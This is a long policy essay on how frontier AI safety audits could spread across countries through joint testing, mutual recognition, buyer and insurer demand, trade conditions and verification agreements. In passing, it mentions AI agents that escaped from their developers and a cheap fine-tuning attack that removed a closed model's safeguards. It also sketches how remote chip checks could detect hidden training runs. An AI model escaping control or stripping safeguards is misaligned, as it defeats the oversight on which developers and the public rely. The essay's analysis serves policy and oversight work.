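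China is not a member of the network. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compared several groups that could write common standards, including one that largely overlaps with the network. It rated that group high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and described it as best suited to matters on which like-minded countries accept similar levels of risk, such as safety thresholds. For standards that needed China's agreement, it suggested starting with less contentious subjects, such as incident response plans.

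The network's first joint test, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. NIST said the aim was to explore methods rather than to produce new findings about safety. The second test covered ten languages. According to slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, the test's main lessons were that grading is subjective, translation is imperfect and automatic scoring has limits.

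*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third and largest test, which examined AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). In the cybersecurity part, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two open models 119 hacking and coding challenges. They agreed on common settings, with ten attempts at each challenge, and then each varied different settings to see which ones changed the scores.

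Chance made a big difference to the results. On the easier set of 79 challenges, one model solved 45 in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did the same on 39. Two laboratories that each attempted every challenge once could expect to disagree on up to about a quarter of the set by chance alone.

Laboratories could also disagree about how to report identical results. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt. A laboratory that reports the average will put the model's success rate at 20%, while one that measures whether the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts will expect a rate of 89% (1 − 0.8^10). The second figure may be more relevant to a safety audit, since an attacker can usually try again, but a regulator needs to know which figure it is reading.

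When the testers raised one model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, from 0.55 to 1.15, its average score on the easier set fell by 39%. The other model's score hardly changed. In their list of key findings, Seah and colleagues attribute the fall to the wrong model. The error does no harm here, but a foreign regulator who received only the summary could not have spotted it.

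Some failures had more to do with the test computers than with the models. A search of the records for the easier set found signs of such faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One challenge required a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, though an ordinary browser could. Another gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Better models would probably have worked around these faults, but a laboratory with a different network connection might have reported a higher score for the same model.

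A common protocol could fix most of this by specifying the settings, the number of attempts and the test environment. Grading is harder to standardise. In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of personal information, two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and human graders then checked it. The AI graders disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language, and were usually more lenient. The humans also had to make difficult decisions, such as whether an agent that sends a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name has leaked private information or done its job. Countries have different privacy laws and customs, so two competent laboratories could give different answers for good reasons.

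These results come from small tests of models now well behind the frontier, and the institutes were looking for problems with their methods. They analysed the cyber results by model, test set and setting. The most useful next step for recognition would be for several institutes to run the same test on the same model without conferring, then publish the differences between their scores.

### Evidence that cannot leave the country

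Recognising another country's audit helps keep an unreleased model secret. If ten countries each ran their own audit, ten teams would have access to the model, and any of them could leak its secrets or get hacked. Recognition would cut this to one team, but the other nine countries would then have to rely on evidence that they may not be allowed to see.

Suppose a British evaluator reports that a model gave usable help with a dangerous pathogen in 14 of 100 attempts. The simplest way for a Canadian regulator to check whether the other 86 answers were harmless would be to read them, but the British government may not want to send anyone a file that contains instructions for making a pathogen. The evaluator may also have promised to protect the developer's trade secrets. The test questions are also sensitive, because if they leak, a developer can train its next model to pass the test. Cyber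 evaluations have a similar problem, since the record of a successful attack may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed.

Christoph's standard summary would avoid much of this, because it describes how the evaluators worked and leaves out the model's answers. The Canadian regulator could use it to reject a weak evaluation, but it would not show that a well-designed evaluation had reached the wrong result.

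Canada could instead send a security-cleared official to London to read a sample of the answers without taking copies. Or it could test the evaluator by supplying a model with a hidden ability that only Canada knows about and checking whether the evaluator finds it. The test would give Canada direct evidence of the evaluator's competence without exposing any developer's secrets, though it wouldn't prove that every later audit was right.

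Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest exploring privacy-preserving audits and hardware attestation, in which a computer produces a signed record of the software it ran. Such a record could help show that the evaluator tested the same model that the developer sells in Canada, but not that the evaluator graded the answers correctly.

A regulator that distrusts a foreign audit may also have difficulty demanding the underlying material from the developer. Meltzer notes that some trade agreements bar governments from requiring access to source code as a condition of entering their markets, with exceptions for legitimate aims such as consumer protection. It is unclear whether a model's trained parameters count as source code, or whether a safety audit would always fall under an exception.

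The network's joint tests mostly avoided these problems by using public test sets and models that anyone could download. A joint test of an unreleased model, with questions that had to stay secret, would be much closer to the audits that governments would have to recognise.

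## The case for leaving the demand to buyers and insurers

Mutual recognition helps only after somebody has required a first audit. Either a government or a customer can impose that requirement. A bank, for example, can refuse to sign a contract for a developer's model until an outside auditor has examined the model. If enough customers do the same, the developer will need an audit wherever it is based. The main attraction of this approach is that it requires no new law or agreement between governments.

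Insurers can add to the pressure by charging certified companies less, refusing to cover uncertified ones, or excluding losses that AI causes from ordinary business policies.

### How a certificate spreads without a law

A large customer can't inspect hundreds of suppliers, so it requires a certificate in its contracts. Suppliers that want the business pay for an audit and can show the result to their other customers. Once most suppliers have the certificate, buyers begin to suspect that something is wrong with those that don't. Certified suppliers may also ask their own suppliers for certificates, since those suppliers' mistakes could get them into trouble.

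The payment-card industry spread PCI DSS in this way. PCI DSS is a set of security requirements for anyone who stores, processes or transmits cardholder data. An industry council maintains the text, and Visa enforces it through the banks that handle merchants' card payments. According to Visa's *PCI DSS compliance information*, these banks are responsible for the compliance of their merchants and of the service companies the merchants use.

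The figures below are for the United States and come from Visa (2008), Finextra's *Visa talks up merchant PCI compliance* (2007) and Visa's *U.S. PCI DSS Compliance Status* (2015).

| Date | Largest merchants with validated compliance | Medium-sized merchants with validated compliance |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 | about 12% | no figure |
| December 2006 | 36% | 15% |
| September 2007 | 65% | 43% |
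| December 2007 | 77% | 62% |
| June 2015 | 95% | 93% |

In December 2006 Visa announced deadlines, fines and a $20 million incentive programme. From October 2007 it charged banks $25,000 a month for each of their largest merchants that had missed the deadline. That is $300,000 a year, or at most five cents per transaction for a merchant with more than six million transactions a year. Visa credits its mix of incentives, education and fines for the rise in compliance. It is hard to tell how much each contributed, because retailers must also have been worried by the theft of 45.7 million card numbers from the retailer TJX, which TJX disclosed in 2007.

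Visa had less success with small merchants. In 2015 it described compliance among its roughly five million smallest merchants as "moderate" for those using stand-alone card terminals and lower for those using more complicated software. Compliance should be easier to secure among frontier AI developers because there are so few to check.

Companies also found it hard to stay compliant. Verizon, which assesses companies against PCI DSS, found that full compliance fell from 55.4% of organisations in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. The 2019 figure is based on 334 validation reports from many countries, so it isn't comparable with Visa's figures for American merchants. The standard also changes slowly. Verizon (2024) counted 11 updates in 21 years, and a frontier AI standard would probably need revising much more often.

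Software companies face similar demands, but from many customers instead of Visa alone. Since 2011, American accountants have issued SOC reports on how well service providers, such as cloud and payroll companies, control their customers' data. SOC 2 deals with security. *The Rise of SOC 2*, by the audit firm Schellman, describes a survey of the firm's clients in which 45% had undergone the examination because their customers demanded it, another 45% to stay competitive, and only 10% on their own initiative. The survey is undated and covers one auditor's clients, so it can't show how common the reports are, but it fits the idea that customers created the demand.

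Demand for SOC 2 reports was still growing in 2026, and so were worries about their quality. Vendors now promise faster and cheaper reports, and accountants quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* fear that the reports will lose credibility. Many buyers probably need a report only for their files and have little reason to insist on a thorough one. Visa and its banks have more reason to care about thoroughness, since stolen card numbers cost them money.

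A frontier audit would probably need a buyer that, like Visa, can set one demanding standard and penalise those who fail to meet it. A cloud company that resells several developers' models could do this, but it would lose sales whenever it refused to sell a model, and it may own a stake in one of the developers.

### Carmakers, exporters and ISO 14001

Card security mainly protects the people who demand it. ISO 14001, a voluntary standard for environmental management, is a closer precedent for AI safety because pollution mostly harms people other than the buyer. A certified plant must have a written environmental policy, set its own measurable targets, put a senior manager in charge and have an accredited outside auditor check the system every year.

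The standard dates from September 1996. By December 1999, about 13,370 organisations in 75 countries had certificates, according to Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000). Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) puts the number of certificates at 676,232.

Large manufacturers contributed to this. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (Berliner and Prakash, 2013) reports that General Motors, Ford and BMW required their overseas suppliers to hold the certificate, and that Airbus and Boeing strongly encouraged it. It also cites a study of Japanese plants, in which certified plants were 50% more likely than others to demand specific environmental practices from their own suppliers. A government that imposed such conditions on imports could violate trade law, but a private company can choose its suppliers as it likes.

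In *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006), Prakash and Potoski used data on 108 countries over seven years to test whether exports spread ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. They found that trade encouraged firms to adopt it if firms in their country's main export markets had already done so.

Berliner and Prakash later estimated the size of the effect for 129 countries between 1997 and 2009. They gave each country a score for the customers it sells to:

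score of country *i* = sum over all destinations *j* of (certified plants in *j* × share of *i*'s exports that go to *j*)

Suppose a country sends 60% of its exports to a neighbour with 10,000 certified plants and 40% to one with 500. Its score is 6,200. If the shares were reversed, its score would be 4,300. Berliner and Prakash then estimated how the number of certificates in a country depended on its score a year earlier, after allowing for income, the size of the economy, certificates for quality management and any fixed differences between countries.

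They expected the score to matter most in corrupt countries. If foreign customers assume that local factories bribe their way out of environmental law, a clean factory needs another way to prove that it is clean. The results fit this expectation. For a country about as corrupt as Nigeria or Paraguay, and average in other respects, a rise in the score from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it was associated with 3.27 more certificates. That increase is noticeable next to the median of 18 but tiny next to the mean of 735, which is high because a few countries have very many certificates. In countries with as little corruption as Slovenia or Uruguay, the effect disappeared.

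If AI buyers behave the same way, they will press hardest for audits where they don't trust the developer's own regulator. Foreign customers of American developers might push for them, because the US has no federal audit requirement. The comparison is loose, though, since having no law is a different problem from having officials who take bribes to ignore one.

Not every study found that trade mattered. Delmas and Montiel (2008) found no significant effect of trade in the chemical industry across 113 countries from 2000 to 2003. Firms there were more likely to adopt the standard if they had experience with other voluntary standards, if their government supported it, or if international campaign groups were active in the country. *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001* (Liston-Heyes and Heyes, 2019) combined the results of 20 years of research. It found substantial publication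 bias, meaning that studies reporting an effect were more likely to be published, but an effect remained after correcting for this. So exports probably do spread the certificate, though less than the published studies suggest.

### Did the certificates reduce pollution?

All these studies count certificates, which can increase in a country without its air pollution falling. Potoski and Prakash studied the effect on behaviour separately in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*. They analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations.

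The effect on pollution was small. In *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution* (2013), Potoski and Prakash found that a 1% increase in a country's adoption was associated with about 0.064% less sulphur dioxide, but found no significant link with water pollution. If the sulphur dioxide relationship held for large changes, doubling the number of certificates would cut emissions by about 4%. Their *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (2014) linked adoption to better air quality only in countries with less stringent environmental rules, and again found no significant link with water pollution.

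Their explanation is that regulators and campaigners notice dirty air more than dirty water, so firms concentrate on the air. AI developers could have a similar incentive. Customers notice when a model invents facts or leaks their data, so a developer that wants to please them will work on those faults first. Hardly any customers would find out in ordinary use that the model could help someone make a pathogen.

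### Certificates for AI in 2026

The closest AI counterpart of ISO 14001 is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard from 2023. The certification industry has been preparing for it. ISO (2025) published requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates, and that November BSI became the first certifier with British accreditation for the standard (ITWeb, *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification*, 2025). Its uptake is harder to measure. Global STD's list of certificates for 2024 covers 16 management standards but not ISO/IEC 42001.

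It also matters who holds the certificate. KPMG Canada (2026), an accounting and consulting firm, obtained one as part of governing AI in its own operations, and says the experience helps it advise clients. That may reassure its clients, but an auditor who checks how a firm manages its use of AI doesn't test the models the firm buys.

Model developers can also get the same certificate. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026), an unofficial guide, states that Anthropic received one in January 2025. Certifying a developer is closer to auditing a company's safety controls, but the certificate covers the management system and does not depend on whether a model passes a test for dangerous abilities.

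Another kind of certificate covers AI agents. It is based on AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has raised $15 million, according to Fortune (2025). According to the assurance company LRQA, an auditor examines the agent provider's policies, controls and technical safeguards, and the agents face thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. Early adopters include the software companies UiPath and Intercom. Since June 2026, companies in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, have been able to show buyers the AIUC-1 mark in their listing.

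An AIUC-1 audit tests the product that a business customer will use, and so indirectly tests the model inside it. If an agent runs on another company's model, the auditor sees that model only as the agent's maker does, with the developer's safeguards on. The auditor would therefore find it difficult to learn what the model could do without those safeguards.

At least one insurance policy already depends on this certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain a policy backed by AIUC-1, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The policy covers what the company's voice agents do when customers deploy them.

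The arrangement has an obvious conflict of interest. The security writer Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money themselves if the agents they certified caused losses. This is a fair point, and an auditor that insures nothing and is paid by the company it audits can't make it.

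In 2024, an expert group convened by several institutes found a "limited demand signal" for AI certification (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *Artificial Intelligence Certification*, 2024). The group asked governments to create demand, with help from private organisations that have large purchasing budgets. *From regulation to innovation* (Ducouret and Iranfar, 2025) claims that purchasers in government, healthcare and infrastructure increasingly demand certification before they award contracts, but it doesn't name a contract or tender that required it.

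Even a real requirement in a contract might not involve a frontier developer. Suppose a British hospital buys software that summarises patients' notes. The hospital could require the seller to show that it manages AI responsibly, to provide a certificate for the software, or to provide an independent audit of the frontier model on which the software runs. For the audit, the seller would have to get a report from the model's developer, which may have little interest in so small a customer. A German ministry or an American agency would have the same choice.

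The China FIREWALL Act, the bill in Congress against Chinese open-weight models, would at least make American agencies consider the model itself and not just its seller, but it would not require an audit.

The certificates that buyers can ask for today don't require an outsider to test a frontier model for the dangers that most worry governments. A large customer could still negotiate such a test, but the public might not hear of it because companies keep most of their contracts private.

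### Harm to people who are not customers

The main objection to this route is that buyers pay to avoid risks to themselves, which can be smaller than the total risk. An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap could be.

If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody uses a model to cause $10 billion of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year. An audit that cost $2 million and halved that chance would save the world $5 million a year on average, well above its price.

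A bank that uses the model might bear 0.001% of the damage, so the audit would be worth $50 a year to it. If the developer has 5,000 such customers, the audit would be worth $250,000 a year to all of them together, an eighth of its cost. Each customer would also prefer the others to pay.

The same bank might pay for an audit of data leaks. If it faced a 1% chance each year of losing $50 million in a leak, and an audit also halved that chance, the audit would save it $250,000 a year on average. Buyers acting on their own would tend to get good audits of leaks and errors but poor audits of catastrophic misuse.

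ISO 14001 is a partial answer to this objection. Carmakers asked suppliers for the certificate even though the pollution fell on somebody else, because campaigners, customers and investors might have blamed them for it. A bank could similarly worry about using a model with a bad reputation. But people can connect a car to the factory that made its parts much more easily than a bank to an attack by a stranger who used the same model.

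The threat to buy elsewhere is also weaker when only a few companies sell frontier models. If all of them refuse the audit, a customer has to drop the demand or go without a frontier model.

Supporters can reply that some buyers bear a much wider range of losses than a bank does. A government pays for hospitals, emergency services and repairs after a disaster. If it expected to bear half of the damage in the example, the audit would save it $2.5 million a year, so it could pay for the whole audit and still save money. It might not have to pay if the developer wanted the government's business enough to accept the audit as a condition of sale.

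Insurers are in a weaker position than this reply suggests. An insurer that covers the developer pays only if the developer is liable, and only up to the policy's limit. With a limit of $500 million, its expected payout for the disaster would be at most $500,000 a year, and the audit would save it $250,000, which is no more than all the customers together would save. Clearer liability for large-scale harm, which governments promised to work on in the Paris Call, would make insurers more likely to have to pay, but it would not raise the limit. Insurers could also respond by excluding catastrophic losses from their policies, and then they would have no reason to ask for the audit.

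Governments therefore have the best reason of any buyer to demand a frontier audit. Their demand could also start the audit market because, as the Schwartz Reisman Institute's expert group noted, certifiers invest in methods and training only if they expect customers.

The group added that governments must first decide what certification is supposed to achieve, since standards committees have no mandate to decide that for society. The wording of a tender would depend on that decision. A developer could use ISO/IEC 42001 certification to meet a buyer's request for "an AI safety certificate", but it would not be enough if the buyer requested an independent test of whether the model, with its safeguards off, can help someone make a pathogen.

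## The case against using trade to govern AI safety

Market-access conditions, mutual recognition and buyer requirements all rely on commerce to spread safety rules from one country to another. Free traders fear that this approach will mostly damage commerce. Supporters of a direct agreement between the leading AI powers think this approach misses the models that matter most, and advocates of open release think it could make the world less safe.

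### Protection in disguise

A government that wants to shield its own AI companies can write a safety test that foreign companies find hard to pass. CCIA's *Rules of the Road* (2023) raised this worry about extra duties the EU was then considering for models trained with a lot of computation or data. CCIA, a trade association representing the American technology industry, warned that unless such categories rested on demonstrable risks, governments could design them to "simply target models of disfavored countries".

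A rule can burden foreign companies more than domestic ones without naming a country. A threshold of 10^25 operations applies equally to everyone, but most developers above it are American or Chinese, so a strict European test would cost European companies relatively little. CCIA suspected that the EU preferred prescriptive rules partly because it lacked large AI companies.

Even a fair rule can be enforced unfairly, as food exporters have found. China rejected American food products 222 times in 2023, 476 times in 2024 and 760 times in 2025, according to the farming news service Agri-Pulse. After the United States raised tariffs on China in 2025, Chinese inspectors turned away a third of American poultry exports in June and 35% in July. They reported traces of furazolidone, a banned drug that the head of an American poultry export council says producers haven't used since the early 1990s.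 Rejections of European pork also surged in the summer of 2024, when the EU was investigating Chinese subsidies.

Fred Gale, the former US government economist who compiled the American figures, thinks many of the rejections were probably legitimate. This is partly why the method works so well, since an exporter who suspects retaliation can't easily tell which rejections were legitimate, let alone prove that the others were retaliation.

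An AI regulator would have even more room for discretion. A second laboratory can test the same chicken for the same drug, but grading an AI agent's behaviour is more subjective, as the international network found in its joint tests.

Free traders also object that proving compliance burdens small exporters most. In May 2026 UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, estimated that "non-tariff measures", which include technical rules, health requirements and certification, cost exporters more than tariffs do in 88% of countries, according to Down To Earth's *Non-tariff barriers now cost more than tariffs for most countries*. The least developed countries lose about 10% of their exports to G20 markets because they can't meet the requirements, as the Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported. If a government fails to give proper notice of a new rule, the uncertainty can cost as much as a 28%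 tariff.

Exporters without a local laboratory have to send their goods through a third country for checks. News Ghana's *Hidden Trade Rules Now Cost More Than Tariffs, UNCTAD Warns* reports that almost half of Ghana's exporters in a survey of 960 traders faced obstacles of this general kind.

Trager and colleagues' plan would affect even the poorest countries, which don't export frontier models, because it covers any product that a firm developed with the help of AI. A test that applied only to frontier models would hardly affect them. Suppose a furniture maker had to spend $20,000 a year documenting which models its designers used. That would be 0.2% of export sales for a company that exports $10 million of furniture, but 20% for one that exports $100,000. The smaller company would probably stop exporting. UNCTAD has named supply-chain preconditions, export controls and investment screening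 among the reasons why developing countries find it hard to enter sectors such as AI (Global Issues' *Global trade reaches record $35 trillion despite conflicts* (2026)).

Free traders could rule out the trade route only by showing that governments can't write a compulsory test that is both useful and hard to abuse, or that every such test would cost more than the harm it prevented. Their evidence shows neither. Even in 2025, China let in about 91% of American poultry exports. UNCTAD accepts that non-tariff measures serve legitimate purposes, estimates that better transparency would cut their cost by about 19%, and recommends that countries align or recognise one another's standards. CCIA doesn't oppose testing or certification as long as the examiner doesn't need the source code, and it would like governments to rely on international standards.

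Supporters of market-access conditions can therefore answer most of the objection by keeping the condition narrow. They could exempt developers too small to fall under California's SB 53 and drop the rule about AI used in product development. Dropping that rule would weaken the condition, because a developer without a certificate could still earn money from firms that used its model to design their exports.

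They could also accept reports from accredited auditors in other countries, so that officials in the importing country no longer decide whether a model passes. A government that wanted to keep out a foreign model for political reasons would then have to explain why it no longer trusted an auditor it had approved. It might still block the model, but it would find it harder to present a political decision as a safety decision. Trade law also has its own tests for disguised restrictions.

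### Models that nobody sells

A condition on sales may not reach a model that isn't on the market, as with the agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic. China's binding rules have roughly this limit, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* (The Indian Express). They apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then look back at the training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has a continuing role in the laboratory while it develops a model.

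Some researchers would rather governments agree directly on what laboratories may do and then check compliance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency for this. It would monitor companies and data centres, whereas the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would certify countries.

Belfield's proposal would start with national law, under which a developer would notify its government before a frontier training run and, in time, submit a case that the run was acceptably safe. Large data centres would report their chip usage so that nobody could do such a run in secret. The international agency would then check that countries and companies were meeting common standards, at first through published documents and remote monitoring, and perhaps later by visiting data centres.

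An auditor could monitor chips remotely by sending a cryptographic puzzle to a random sample of them. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would return its solution late. The auditor would learn that the chip was busy but not what it was computing, which would protect trade secrets.

An auditor could detect secret chip use by checking a small number of chips. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and its operator secretly uses 2,000 of them. If the auditor challenges 200 chips at random, the chance of missing all 2,000 is 0.98^200, or about 2%. This assumes that the operator can't fake the answers and that the auditor knows the data centre exists.

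Finding a hidden data centre requires other methods. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, while others need its permission or special rules for hardware.

Verification might extend to what a company does with a model internally. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by people who build verification tools, lists claims that a government might want to check, including two that a condition on sales doesn't cover: that the model a company runs for its own AI research is a particular model that has passed certain evaluations, and that training is following the agreed code and data.

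Trade conditions could also make a direct agreement between the United States and China harder to reach. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues that the two countries must keep talks on AI safety separate from their wider economic contest, so that neither uses existential risks as bargaining chips. A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that such talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. If the United States barred Chinese models that lacked an American certificate, many Chinese officials would presumably see this as proof of containment and might be less willing to admit foreign inspectors.

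*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in late November, considers how the US and China could turn general aims into specific claims that can be checked. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The paper notes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and work with governments and industry.

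A direct agreement would make trade conditions unnecessary only if it came soon, covered every country that can train a frontier model, and included its own penalty for cheating.

The first looks unlikely. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect binding and verifiable agreements to take a long time. Trump and Xi apparently agreed at their September summit on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no federal law specifically requires American developers to report safety incidents to their own government. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has stronger powers over its companies but divides those powers among several ministries, and it has no specialised central body for AI safety. Belfield's nuclear model also suggests a long wait, because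 the IAEA took 13 years from its foundation to agree its standard inspection arrangements.

Belfield also thinks an agency made up of US allies, without China, is more likely than one that includes it. China's absence would be a serious gap, though perhaps not a permanent one. *Local detours on a narrow path*, which considers how an AI treaty might fail in China, warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or power to enforce one, but notes that the IAEA already carries out inspections in China's civil nuclear sector.

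As a penalty, Belfield proposes that members refuse to export the most advanced chips to any country that the agency hasn't found compliant. This is itself a trade condition, but it applies to chips instead of AI products, so it would affect even a laboratory that never sells anything. It depends on frontier training continuing to need huge numbers of advanced chips, and Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed that.

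Supporters of sales conditions can accept most of Belfield's argument about coverage and still want to start with these conditions. A country can impose them without waiting for the United States and China to agree, and the audits would give evaluators experience that a later inspectorate could use. The certificate would also have to depend on how the developer trained and used its internal models if it were to cover them.

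### Security through open release

Advocates of open release object to putting a gatekeeper between a model and its users. If anyone can download a model, independent researchers can examine it and a hospital can run it on its own computers. No company or government can then switch it off, whereas Anthropic had to switch off two of its models worldwide in June. In *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, Thorbecke describes open release as an antidote to the concentration of power in a few companies.

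*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) develops this into an argument about safety. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts from the fact that hardly any country can train a frontier model. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. For most other countries, adapting a free model is one of the few ways to get AI that they control themselves. Richer countries also adapt free models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0, launched as Japan's largest model, builds on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

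If governments restrict these models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to use them secretly, depend more on foreign cloud services, or turn to providers outside Western rules. Authorities would then know less about who was using AI and for what. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. He also cites a smuggling network that evaded American export controls on at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

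Gomes adds that keeping a model's weights private does not solve the problem that worries regulators most. Researchers spent less than $0.20 to remove the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model by retraining it on ten harmful examples through the company's own service.

This evidence shows that people get round restrictions, but not that the restrictions do more harm than good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies use an uncertified open model and each adds one unit of risk. A ban moves 700 of them to a certified service with a fifth of the risk, while 300 keep using the open model in secret. If secrecy doesn't change the risk from those 300, the total falls from 1,000 units to 440. The ban would increase the total only if secrecy nearly tripled the risk from each of them.

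Gomes's argument is stronger if a few users pose most of the risk. If nearly all of it comes from criminals who ignore the ban, the ban mainly inconveniences harmless companies. But this argument applies only to restrictions on use after release, not to checks made before anyone can download a model.

Gomes doesn't claim that open models are safe, and he accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities. He would build the controls into chips and have an international body modelled on the IAEA oversee them. He also suggests looser export rules for chip makers that build in certified safety features, so he too would use trade as an incentive.

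The case for openness would be a decisive objection to using trade only if wide access helped defenders more than attackers for every serious danger, and continued to do so as models improved. This is plausible for some cyberattacks, because the same model that finds a flaw can help to fix it. It is much less plausible for biological weapons, because attackers need to succeed only once and a vaccine may take months to develop and deliver.

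Chinese developers supply practically all up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* In July, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, and the next day Xi Jinping urged a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open?*, 2026).

By November, several of these companies had become more cautious. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level at which "it's actually possible to do harm". Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). DeepSeek then announced that it might stop publishing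 the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous field unless its own analysis documented a margin of safety (Actualno, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, 2026).

Safety may not be the only motive for keeping models closed. Alibaba had already kept some closed, apparently for business reasons, and in October China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Still, the companies with the most experience of open release no longer treat it as safe for every model.

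DeepSeek's policy also suggests the best reply to advocates of openness, which is that an audit need not prevent open release. An auditor could test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them anyway. If the model passed, the developer could publish the weights. The audit matters more for an open model than for a closed one because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

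DeepSeek would do this check itself and document it internally, so outsiders would have to take a lot on trust. An analysis by SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. A government could require an outside check at the same point as a condition of market access, but it would still need some way to enforce this against a model that anyone can download.

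## Have import conditions created inspection abroad?

Governments have changed how they inspect meat, airlines, auditors and banks after another country or group of countries restricted their access to a market, or threatened to. In the four cases below, the change took from under two years to eleven years. In each case, something else happening at the time could explain part of the result.

| Case | Demand | Lever | What changed | Time taken |
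|---|---|---|---|---|
| American pork | Microscopic inspection for parasites | German import ban | The US began inspecting pork for export | 11 years (1880–1891) |
| Mexican aviation | A regulator that meets international safety standards | No new flights to the US | Mexico reformed its aviation law and its regulator | 2 years 4 months (2021–2023) |
| Chinese audit firms | Access for American inspectors | Threat to remove their clients from American stock exchanges | China let the inspectors see audit records | 20 months from the law to the agreement (2020–2022) |
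| Pakistani financial controls | 34 measures against money laundering and terrorist financing | A public list of countries with weak controls | Pakistan passed new laws and enforced them more | 4 years 4 months (2018–2022) |

### American pork and German sugar

Trichinae are roundworms that live in the muscles of pigs and can kill people who eat the meat raw or undercooked. Germans ate a lot of raw ham and sausage. *Dangerous Meat?* (Spiekermann, 2010) reports 8,500 documented cases and 513 deaths in Germany before 1880. German officials doubted that they could change people's tastes, so they relied on inspection by microscope, with about 25,000 inspectors by 1880.

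Americans usually cooked their pork, and on average fewer than five a year died of the disease. Their government saw little reason to pay for a system like Germany's, which by the late 1890s cost at least $3 million a year, about a quarter more than the US spent on its entire Department of Agriculture.

European countries began banning American pork in 1879. Germany banned all of it except ham and bacon in June 1880, and extended the ban to those in 1883. Many other countries soon lifted their bans, partly to avoid retaliation, but Germany insisted that the US reform its slaughterhouses and set up reliable microscopic inspection of pork for export.

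Americans called Germany's ban on their pork protectionist, with some justification. Germany had raised its tariffs in 1879, and its inspectors found trichinae in about 4% of American pork products, a rate similar to that in German pigs. Most southern German states accepted the ban although they had no comparable inspection system of their own. But the historians Suellen Hoy and Walter Nugent took Germany's health concerns seriously and, according to American Heritage, came to see the ban as a step in disease control. The ban would have put the same pressure on American meat packers whichever motive lay behind it.

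By 1884, four official American reports had recommended microscopic inspection, at least for exports, mainly to help the export trade. Congress passed an inspection act in 1890, but it didn't satisfy Germany. A second act in 1891 made inspection and labelling compulsory for exported meat. Germany lifted its ban that September and agreed to accept American inspection certificates, much as Canada accepts a Korean certificate in the second step of the kettle example.

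By then, Germany's sugar exports were also at risk. The American tariff act of 1890 removed the duty on sugar but let the president restore it for any country whose duties on American products he considered "reciprocally unjust or unreasonable", according to American Foreign Relations' *Reciprocity 1860 1922*. The US agriculture secretary, Jeremiah Rusk, suggested using this power against German beet sugar if the pork ban continued.

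The threat to German sugar may well explain why Germany accepted the American pork inspections so quickly. Germany had held out against earlier threats, including one against its wine, but gave way within a year of the new tariff. The threat doesn't explain why the Americans started inspecting, since they would have had little reason to buy microscopes if they had expected it to end Germany's pork ban by itself. Spiekermann thinks the health arguments succeeded and that pressure on sugar was part of the reason for lifting the ban. This seems right, though Germany might have accepted a weaker inspection system, or none, to save its sugar trade.

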